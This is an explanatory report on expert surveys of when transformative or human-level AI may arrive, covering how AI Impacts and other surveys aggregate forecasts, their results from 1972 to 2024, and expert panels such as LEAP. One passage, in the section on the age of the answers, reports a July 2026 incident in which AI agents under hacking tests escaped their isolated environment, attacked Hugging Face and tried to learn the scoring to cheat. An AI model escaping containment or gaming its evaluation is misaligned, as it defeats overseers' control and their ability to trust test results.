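# Expert Surveys on the Chance of Transformative AI This Century and How to Read Them

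## What the surveys ask and how answers become a single number

In expert surveys on AI timelines, people who work on or study artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers have run these surveys on and off since the 1970s. Some reached only a few dozen people, while the largest were emailed to about twenty thousand published researchers. Newspapers and policy papers usually quote a single year from them, such as 2047, or a single percentage, such as the chance of human-level AI before 2100.

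Survey organisers calculate the single number from the replies, and hardly any respondents give that number themselves. The result can change by decades depending on how the organisers define the AI system, what form the question takes and how they do the calculation. The best documented example is the series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

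### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so AI of any design can qualify. A rapid AI transition is a change of that size completed within years or a few decades.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an AI's ability to match skilled people across most intellectual work, but each survey defines it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, defined AGI as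 a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A program with no body could meet the Cybernews definition, but whether it could meet RAND's depends on how much economically valuable work is physical.

AI Impacts uses two terms of its own instead of AGI in its main questions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself a qualification, such as sitting on a jury. A machine that beat people at 95 out of every 100 tasks would be AGI by most definitions but would not be HLMI.

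The abbreviation HLMI has also changed meaning between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used it for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The AI Impacts definition is much stricter, since it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the HLMI dates from the two sources are not directly comparable.

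Respondents answer with credences, which are degrees of belief in a claim, stated as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 30% in HLMI by 2043 thinks it is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. Unlike an insurer's estimate of house fires, this figure isn't based on a record of past cases. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on its survey methods recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

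### A date for capability and a date for social change

HLMI could arrive decades before it transforms the economy. Suppose that in 2040 a laboratory finishes a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person. A forecast that HLMI would arrive in 2040 would then be correct. But if hospitals take ten years to certify the machine, factories replace their equipment only as it wears out, and several countries restrict its use in law and teaching, machines might not do half of all work until 2070. Anyone who had read the forecast as the date of a new industrial revolution would be wrong by about thirty years.

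AI Impacts builds this separation into its survey questions by telling respondents on both HLMI and FAOL to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Their answers therefore concern what machines could do, and a reader who wants a date for social change has to add an estimate of the delay. Few forecasters state one, but the blog post Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separately forecasts what it calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. For comparison, it notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

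Transformative AI could also arrive before HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, points out that an AI might transform the economy without being general. Machines that did two thirds of all office work but could not wire a house or nurse a patient might well count as transformative AI, even if HLMI remained far off. So a transition could come before or after the HLMI date.

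Even careful readers confuse feasibility with adoption. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to different targets (technical capability, operational deployment, societal transformation), yet they describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instruction rules out. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may also have taken FAOL to mean adoption, despite the wording. If so, the published FAOL dates are partly forecasts of social change, to an extent nobody has measured.

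Respondents to the HLMI question must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their answers are therefore conditional on no war, collapse or similar event halting research. An unconditional estimate has to include the chance of such a disruption. If someone gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2060 assuming science continues undisturbed, and sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule it out, their overall probability is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The wording doesn't specify whether a legal ban on advanced AI research would count as a negative disruption. The FAOL question has no such condition, so even a respondent who regarded the two milestones as one event could consistently give FAOL a later date.

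### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts asks each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats, because a single year doesn't show how sure the person is. Two people asked only "When will this happen?" may both answer 2045, though one means some time in the 2040s and the other means it could be next year or never.

In the fixed-probabilities format, AI Impacts asks respondents in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years format, it asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL and most other milestones, the longest period is 50 years. The 40-year period for HLMI began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

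The organisers assign each person a format at random and use it throughout that person's survey to limit confusion. The fixed-years format produces later dates, even though both formats ask about the same beliefs and should give consistent answers. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance within 20 years should also name 20 years as the time to a 50% chance. The organisers combine the two groups with equal weight because they do not know which is nearer the truth.

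### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses three steps to combine many respondents' probability curves over years into a single curve, which it calls an aggregate forecast.

First the organisers clean the answers. They convert a reply of "2033" to ten years, and they drop replies that give a lower probability for a later date, since anything that has happened by one date has also happened by every later date. They keep replies of "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100,000,000 years for the 2023 survey.

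Next they fit a curve to each person's three points. The curve is a cumulative distribution function F(t), which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years and rises from 0 towards 1. AI Impacts uses the gamma family, whose curves are determined by a shape k and a scale θ. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the person's three probabilities and the curve.

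Last, they average the curves. For each future year they take every respondent's probability, add them up and divide by the number of respondents:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which A(t) reaches one half. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, the average covered 1,714 people and reached one half in 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the date was 2042 in the 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

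*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, gives two practical reasons for fitting curves to the raw answers. First, "within 20 years" meant 2042 to someone answering in 2022 and 2043 to someone answering a year later, so comparing rounds by calendar year requires values between the points each person gave. Second, some people supplied years and others supplied probabilities, and there is no direct way to average the two kinds of answer until each person's answers have been turned into a curve.

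A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Respondents never see the curves fitted to their answers, and some curves differ greatly from those answers. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. The aggregate hardly changed when he repeated the analysis with a different measure of fit, with other standard families of curve, and with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Most of the original fits were acceptable, although he says he does not fully understand why the poor ones affect the aggregate so little.

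The averaging method turned out to matter far more.

### An example with three respondents

Three hypothetical people answer a survey in 2025. Ana gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, Ben by 2045 and Carla by 2150.

The median is the middle answer, Ben's 2045. The mean is (2030 + 2045 + 2150) / 3 = 2075, thirty years later, because Carla's answer of 2150 raises the average.

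To average the curves, we need a full curve for each person. We use a simple one in which the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every m years. Here m is the person's time to 50%, which is 5 years for Ana, 20 for Ben and 125 for Carla. The chance that HLMI arrives within t years is then F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), which is the gamma curve with shape 1. The table gives these probabilities, with their average and median.

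| By the year | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% | 16% |
| 2045 | 94% | 50% | 10% | 51% | 50% |
| 2075 | over 99% | 82% | 24% | 69% | 82% |
| 2100 | over 99% | 93% | 34% | 76% | 93% |
| 2150 | over 99% | 99% | 50% | 83% | 99% |

The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2044, so the same three people's answers support the headlines "experts expect HLMI in 2045", "in 2075" and "in 2044". The median and the averaged curve nearly agree here, but only near 50%. The median curve, which is Ben's, reaches 90% in 2091. The averaged curve doesn't reach 90% until 2242, because Carla's doubts keep the average lower long after Ana and Ben are almost certain.

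Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data for every milestone he plotted. The median curve starts below the averaged one, overtakes it later, and implies more confidence overall. He prefers the median, mainly because taking the middle probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year at each probability. However, he has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

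He objects much more firmly to averaging the years themselves, as in the 2075 headline. A forecast can't go below zero years but has no upper limit, so a few enormous replies can dominate the mean. If Carla answers "never", entered as 100,000,000 years, the mean wait rises from 50 years to about 33 million, while the median stays at 2045. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2048, four years later than before, but it now levels off at two thirds and reaches 90% only in the far future. Something similar happened in 2023 among people asked in how many years FAOL would be 50% likely. Their median reply was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

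Some specialists in combining forecasts recommend another average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 5% for both pairs, despite the tenfold difference between 1% and 0.1%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. He could not use this method because in almost any year some of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1, and a single such value pulls the whole result to 0 or 1.

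A single curve, however it is computed, doesn't show how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the aggregate in the published graphs shows how precisely the organisers know the average, not how closely respondents agree. A large sample makes the band narrow even when opinions vary widely. When Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, the median chance of full automation by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%.

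### Reading off a chance for "this century"

AI Impacts did not ask anyone for the chance of HLMI or FAOL by 2100. In the 2023 survey, the longest fixed period ended in 2063 for HLMI and in 2073 for FAOL. People in the fixed-probabilities format could name any year, but their median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, or 2073, so many of them also gave no year as late as 2100. Estimates for this century therefore have to come from the fitted curve. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the curves reached 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL in 2110, which implies that the chances by 2100 are slightly below those figures.

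The choice of curve can affect a 50% date much more than a chance by 2100. In the fixed-years format, the median answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. If one respondent gave exactly these answers in 2023, a gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 94 years would fit all three to within a percentage point, and so would a lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times. The two curves give similar chances by 2100, 20% for the gamma and 18% for the lognormal. But the gamma curve reaches 50% in 2181 and the lognormal 71 years later, in 2252, because reaching 50% requires extrapolating much further beyond 2073, the last year the respondent was asked about. The small effect of the curve family on the aggregate suggests that such differences may largely cancel out across many respondents.

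A more serious problem with the FAOL figure for 2100, whichever curve is used, is that very few respondents gave a probability close to it. Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for that year and found two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The average, a little under 50%, falls between them.

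## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2024

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, ran the earliest known poll of this kind in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of a human adult. Almost all of them answered 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years, in roughly equal numbers. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible.

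About three decades passed before other researchers ran polls about human-level AI, and several of those polls covered only attendees of a single conference.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. One group had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Another had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most AI researchers did not work on at the time. The other two were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

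Each person named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom used HLMI in a looser sense, to mean a machine that can do most human professions. Respondents then assumed that such a machine existed and estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its creation, and within thirty. Müller and Bostrom called this later stage superintelligence. The table gives the median answers.

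| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

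Müller and Bostrom summarised the dates as a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2040 to 2050 range is a better summary than the combined median of 2040, which is also the median of the AGI group alone. That group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the other three groups had medians eight to ten years later. About one respondent in six said the chance would never reach 90%.

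Müller and Bostrom also concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This conclusion depends much more on the AGI group, whose median answer was 90%. The median among the most-cited researchers was 50%, so they did not lean either way. Their answers are probably the best guide in the survey to what leading AI researchers thought in 2013, although only 29 of them responded.

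### The first AI Impacts survey and a follow-up in 2019

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. This population was more clearly defined than one based on attending an event or belonging to a society. The 352 respondents' aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

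That is eleven to twenty-one years later than Müller and Bostrom's range. The stricter AI Impacts definition of HLMI must account for some of the gap, but the two surveys also reached different people, so nobody can say how much. Answers to the question on full automation of labor (FAOL) were much later still, with a median of 100 years for a 50% chance.

Respondents also compared the pace of AI progress in the first and second halves of their careers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports that 65% thought progress was faster in the second half and 11% in the first. Six years before ChatGPT, then, most of these researchers already thought AI progress had sped up.

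Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019 among authors at the same two conferences, and 296 people answered the forecasting questions. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That date is close to the 2016 forecast for HLMI, a harder milestone because it covers every task and adds a condition on cost. The easier milestone should get an earlier date, so if the wording had no other influence, the 2019 respondents were a little more cautious than those of 2016.

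AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of Zhang and colleagues' 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own, because they reworded many questions and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot.

One part of the 2019 study avoids some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016 and found that the group's aggregate date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. A change in who was invited can't explain that shift. But the group was small, and the difference could have been due to chance. At most, the result suggests that researchers in the late 2010s were not rapidly moving their dates earlier.

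### From 2059 to 2042

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions, with few changes, between June and August 2022. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 replied. In aggregate, they forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 36.6 years.

AI Impacts first published this result as 2059 and later as 2060. The first figure seems better, because adding 36.6 years to the middle of the survey period gives early 2059, and Portfolio lists 2059 in its account of the latest round. Sarma and colleagues start from 2060, so they describe the next survey's result as a shift of thirteen years rather than twelve. The question format makes a much larger difference than this extra year. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the aggregate is 29 years for people who named years and 46 for people who named probabilities.

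Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the expected date moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059, while language models went from a minor research topic to products that could write working computer code. AI Impacts described the 2022 timeline as about eight years shorter, which is true of the wait measured from each survey. The wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

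The large shift toward earlier dates came in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. This time it invited authors from six leading venues, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. The forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date for FAOL also moved decades earlier, to 2116. Adamczewski found evidence that HLMI figures have been reported far more widely than FAOL figures.

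AI Impacts also asked when 39 more concrete tasks, such as building a payment website from scratch, would become feasible. The 2023 respondents expected earlier dates for most of the 32 tasks that had also appeared in the 2022 survey, so the change was not limited to a remote milestone that people may find hard to picture.

The twelve-year shift may be a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released between the two rounds. It may also reflect changes to the survey. AI Impacts expanded its sample from two venues to six, which it names as one of the biggest differences between its surveys, and changed the order of some questions. Researchers who publish at the four added venues might have expected HLMI sooner all along. The following round makes the added venues less likely to be the main explanation, because the date came forward another five years while the venues stayed the same.

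AI Impacts collected the answers for that round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. The aggregate forecast reached 50% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2042 and for full automation of labour (FAOL) 56 years later. The organisers say it is unclear why the gap is so large.

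AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls its survey the largest of AI researchers at the time. This seems to be a mistake, because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey. The two totals are not strictly comparable, since the 2023 figure includes everyone who answered at least one question, but even the 2,052 replies received in the later survey are fewer than 2,778.

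| Survey held in | Respondents | HLMI at 50% | Years away | Date moved forward by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 12 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years |

Over the whole series, the predicted wait shrank by 27 years. Eight of those years were due to time passing, and the other 19 came from revisions to the predicted date, nearly all of them made after the summer of 2022.

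Extending the trend would put the next survey's date in the late 2030s, but the trend may not continue. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year has a reason to move it now, so if the respondents as a group had taken all the available evidence into account, their next revision would be as likely to go one way as the other. Three revisions in the same direction could mean that the respondents adjust too slowly, or that AI progress surprised even careful, well-informed forecasters several times in a row. Three revisions are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly as different people answered each time.

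### How fast things would move after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked what would happen after HLMI, using three questions about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems able to do research would improve technology, including AI itself, at a rapidly increasing pace. In the 2023 survey, each person who reached this topic answered only one of the three questions, so each result is based on answers from about 300 people.

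The first question was about the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up further progress, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
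|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

In all three rounds, sceptics outnumbered believers. Between 46% and 49% of respondents put the chance at 40% or lower, while 29% to 33% put it above 60%. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 chose "about even". Respondents who agreed with the argument were not necessarily predicting an explosion, because the argument is only that the feedback loop *could* make progress ten times faster. They might still expect regulation or a chip shortage to prevent it.

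For the second question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that it would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement (for example, by a factor of ten). The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The third question concerns machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". In every round, the median estimate was a 10% chance that such machines would exist within two years of HLMI. The median for thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 figures are close to the 5% and 50% given by the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and well below those given by people at the AGI conferences.

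The thirty-year figure of 60% is lower than one might expect, given that AI Impacts explained the phrase as covering machines vastly more capable than people *or* vastly cheaper. By definition, HLMI already costs less than human labour at every task, and thirty more years of falling computing prices could make it vastly cheaper. Perhaps many respondents thought only about capability. If so, the 60% is mainly a forecast of machines far more capable than people, which is how most writers who quote it understand it.

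Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier, but the researchers' answers about what it would lead to hardly changed.

All the answers to the second and third questions are conditional on HLMI, but headlines often omit the condition. Suppose a respondent shares the 2023 figures, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and expects the same effects whenever it arrives. For this person, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and brings a dramatic speed-up within two years is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and the chance that it arrives by then and brings one within thirty years is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The overall chance of a speed-up by 2077 is higher than 40%, because HLMI could also arrive in the 2050s or 2060s and take effect quickly. The headline "80% expect a dramatic acceleration within thirty years" would still misdescribe this person's opinion, and it would also turn a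 probability into a share of respondents.

Respondents did not say why the chance is only 20% after two years, even though machines could by then do every research task more cheaply than people. Another part of the 2022 survey suggests a reason. AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half the researcher effort, and the median answer was 25% less. Respondents thought some other inputs mattered more. They estimated that halving either the work on training data or the progress in algorithms would have reduced AI progress by 50%. If hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, the reduction would have been 60%.

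If progress is proportional to effort raised to some power a, the answer about researchers implies that making progress ten times faster would take roughly 260 times as much effort. Halving the effort leaves 75% of the progress, so 0.5^a = 0.75, which makes a about 0.415, and 10^(1/0.415) is roughly 260. Millions of copies of an AI researcher could supply that much effort, but only once somebody had built and powered the computers to run them, which could easily take more than two years.

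The calculation extrapolates from an answer about halving effort to a 260-fold increase, and it assumes that AI progress works like technological progress in general. A different formula would give a different number, but the calculation shows that someone can consistently believe both that HLMI would transform research and that the effect would take more than two years to appear. Such a person still expects HLMI to bring a rapid AI transition.

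### Differences between individuals

AI Impacts plotted each person's reconstructed 2022 forecast for HLMI and remarked that someone more or less endorsed almost any combination of a year and a probability. The 2023 answers on full automation by 2048 also varied widely.

The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is an average of individual curves, so a typical researcher did not necessarily give 10%. If nine people in a group of ten give a 1% chance and the tenth gives 91%, the average is 10%, although nobody gave that answer. The real answers are less extreme, but the same published curve could come from researchers who are all unsure or from confident researchers who disagree with each other.

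Comparing the mean with the median gives some idea of how answers were spread. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. The median for "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, was 10%, but the mean was 23%, so a minority must have given it far more than the typical respondent did. For "more or less neutral", the median was 20% and the mean was 21%.

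Many respondents had both high hopes and serious fears. AI Impacts reports that 68% of participants thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Sorting respondents into optimists and pessimists and counting each side is therefore misleading.

The researchers also disagreed about how fast they wanted AI to progress. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% said a faster pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the current one. In 2023, 38% had preferred a faster pace and 35% a slower one. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% between the two years.

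### Extinction and disempowerment

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave on average an 18% chance that HLMI would end in an existential catastrophe, although the most-cited authors gave only 8%. AI Impacts has asked since 2022 for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and a version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%. A third version, which named human inability to control AI as the cause, had a median of 10%. These answers are inconsistent, since a disaster can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause. The same inconsistency had appeared in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, because different people answered each version, or that a more specific scenario might sound more plausible. It recurred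 in 2023 in a much larger sample, which is evidence against noise. In the 2024 round, as Portfolio reports, the median for the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small number of them move. Between a third and a half of participants had given 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question, and in 2024 the share across all three versions was 51%. About a quarter gave at least 25%. Like the headline dates, these figures cover widely differing opinions. On a similar question in 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

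### The age of the answers

The most recent of these forecasts are two years old. Everyone who took part in the latest AI Impacts survey answered in December 2024, so they could not use the advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026 as evidence, though some may have foreseen such incidents. In one incident, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it.

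The delay in publication made the problem worse, because for 21 months the latest public answers were from October 2023. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, they gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, although AI Impacts had by then held answers pointing to 2042 for more than a year. Policy papers written before September 2026 will generally cite 2047. Papers written since then may present 2042 as current opinion, even though it describes what researchers thought before two years of unusually fast progress.

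AI Impacts lists no mass survey of HLMI dates after the 2024 round, and no newer one seems to exist. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which would make it larger than any AI Impacts survey, but its organisers set out to study attitudes rather than collect forecasts. Only 3% of those researchers named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person may think that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and still worry more from day to day about disinformation or jobs.

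*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a more recent survey on the risks of AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can reconsider in between. The 272 participants, who took part in late 2025, rated 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures in place, the number fell to five, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The bar for a catastrophe is much lower than in the AI Impacts surveys, whose percentages look far less alarming. The study's examples are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause financial losses of that size.

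## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Different people answered each AI Impacts survey, so a shift in the aggregate date doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A standing panel reduces this problem because the organisers question the same people repeatedly. They can also collect written reasons, compare experts with other groups, and score each person's short-range forecasts as they come due. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated questioning may help separate real changes of view from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

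In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, brought experts and skilled forecasters together in a single long tournament. In June 2025, it began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the first continuous panel of AI experts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants estimated the chances that AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or other causes would kill more than a tenth of humanity or cause human extinction. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding measured record at predicting short-range, mostly geopolitical events. The other 80 were experts on one of the risks or on catastrophic risk in general.

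Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the design and results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and could revise their numbers. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the institute also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded them for accuracy.

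The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The gap hardly narrowed over months of discussion in which each side heard the other's arguments at length, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain it well.

The groups also disagreed about the chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters put it at 3.8%, while 58 experts put it at 16%. The 23 AI specialists among those experts put it at 15%.

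Participants also forecast the chance of explosive growth, meaning that world output would rise by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Only five AI specialists answered this question during the tournament, and their group forecast was 25%. When the institute put the question to 23 AI specialists afterwards, the figure was 5%. The superforecasters' answer barely changed, from 2.75% among 34 people to 3% among 78. The expert figures on growth are therefore nearly useless as a measure of what AI specialists in general believed. About half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual even among the experts who signed up.

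### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three monthly surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute looked for people whom policymakers were likely to consult, such as top-cited researchers, staff of the leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Twelve of the experts had appeared on *Time*'s lists of the most influential people in AI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

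The panel is much smaller than an AI Impacts sample but covers more professions. The number of experts completing each wave fell by 23% from the first to the second, but by only 4% from the second to the third. The institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years and to repeat some questions from the second year on.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. Superforecasters spent 90. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which an honest answer has the best expected score. The Brier score is a simple example. If a forecaster reports a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. Someone whose real credence is q therefore expects a penalty of

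q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. A person who believes something is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%, so exaggeration costs money on average. This works only for questions with an answer that somebody can check in time, which excludes most questions about the later part of the century.

For many questions each panelist gives a central estimate and a range. This lets Murphy and colleagues separate the experts' own uncertainty from the disagreement between them, which a single averaged curve can't do. They fit a curve to each person's answers and split the total variance into two parts:

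total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

The median expert's central estimate was that people will use generative AI in 18% of American work hours in 2030. An individual expert's range typically ran from 9% to 28%, while the central estimates of the middle half of experts ran from 9% to 30%. Across all questions of this kind, the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. Most of these questions concern fairly near-term, measurable things like investment and electricity use, so the split could be quite different for the arrival of AGI.

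Profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings and found a statistically significant difference in 32, where chance alone would produce about 20. With only 60 to 120 people in each group, they could easily have missed moderate differences. Superforecasters' answers were also close to the experts', much closer than in 2022. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress, Murphy and colleagues could not distinguish the two groups in 69% of the forecasts. The superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%.

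### The dispute over the "rapid progress" scenario

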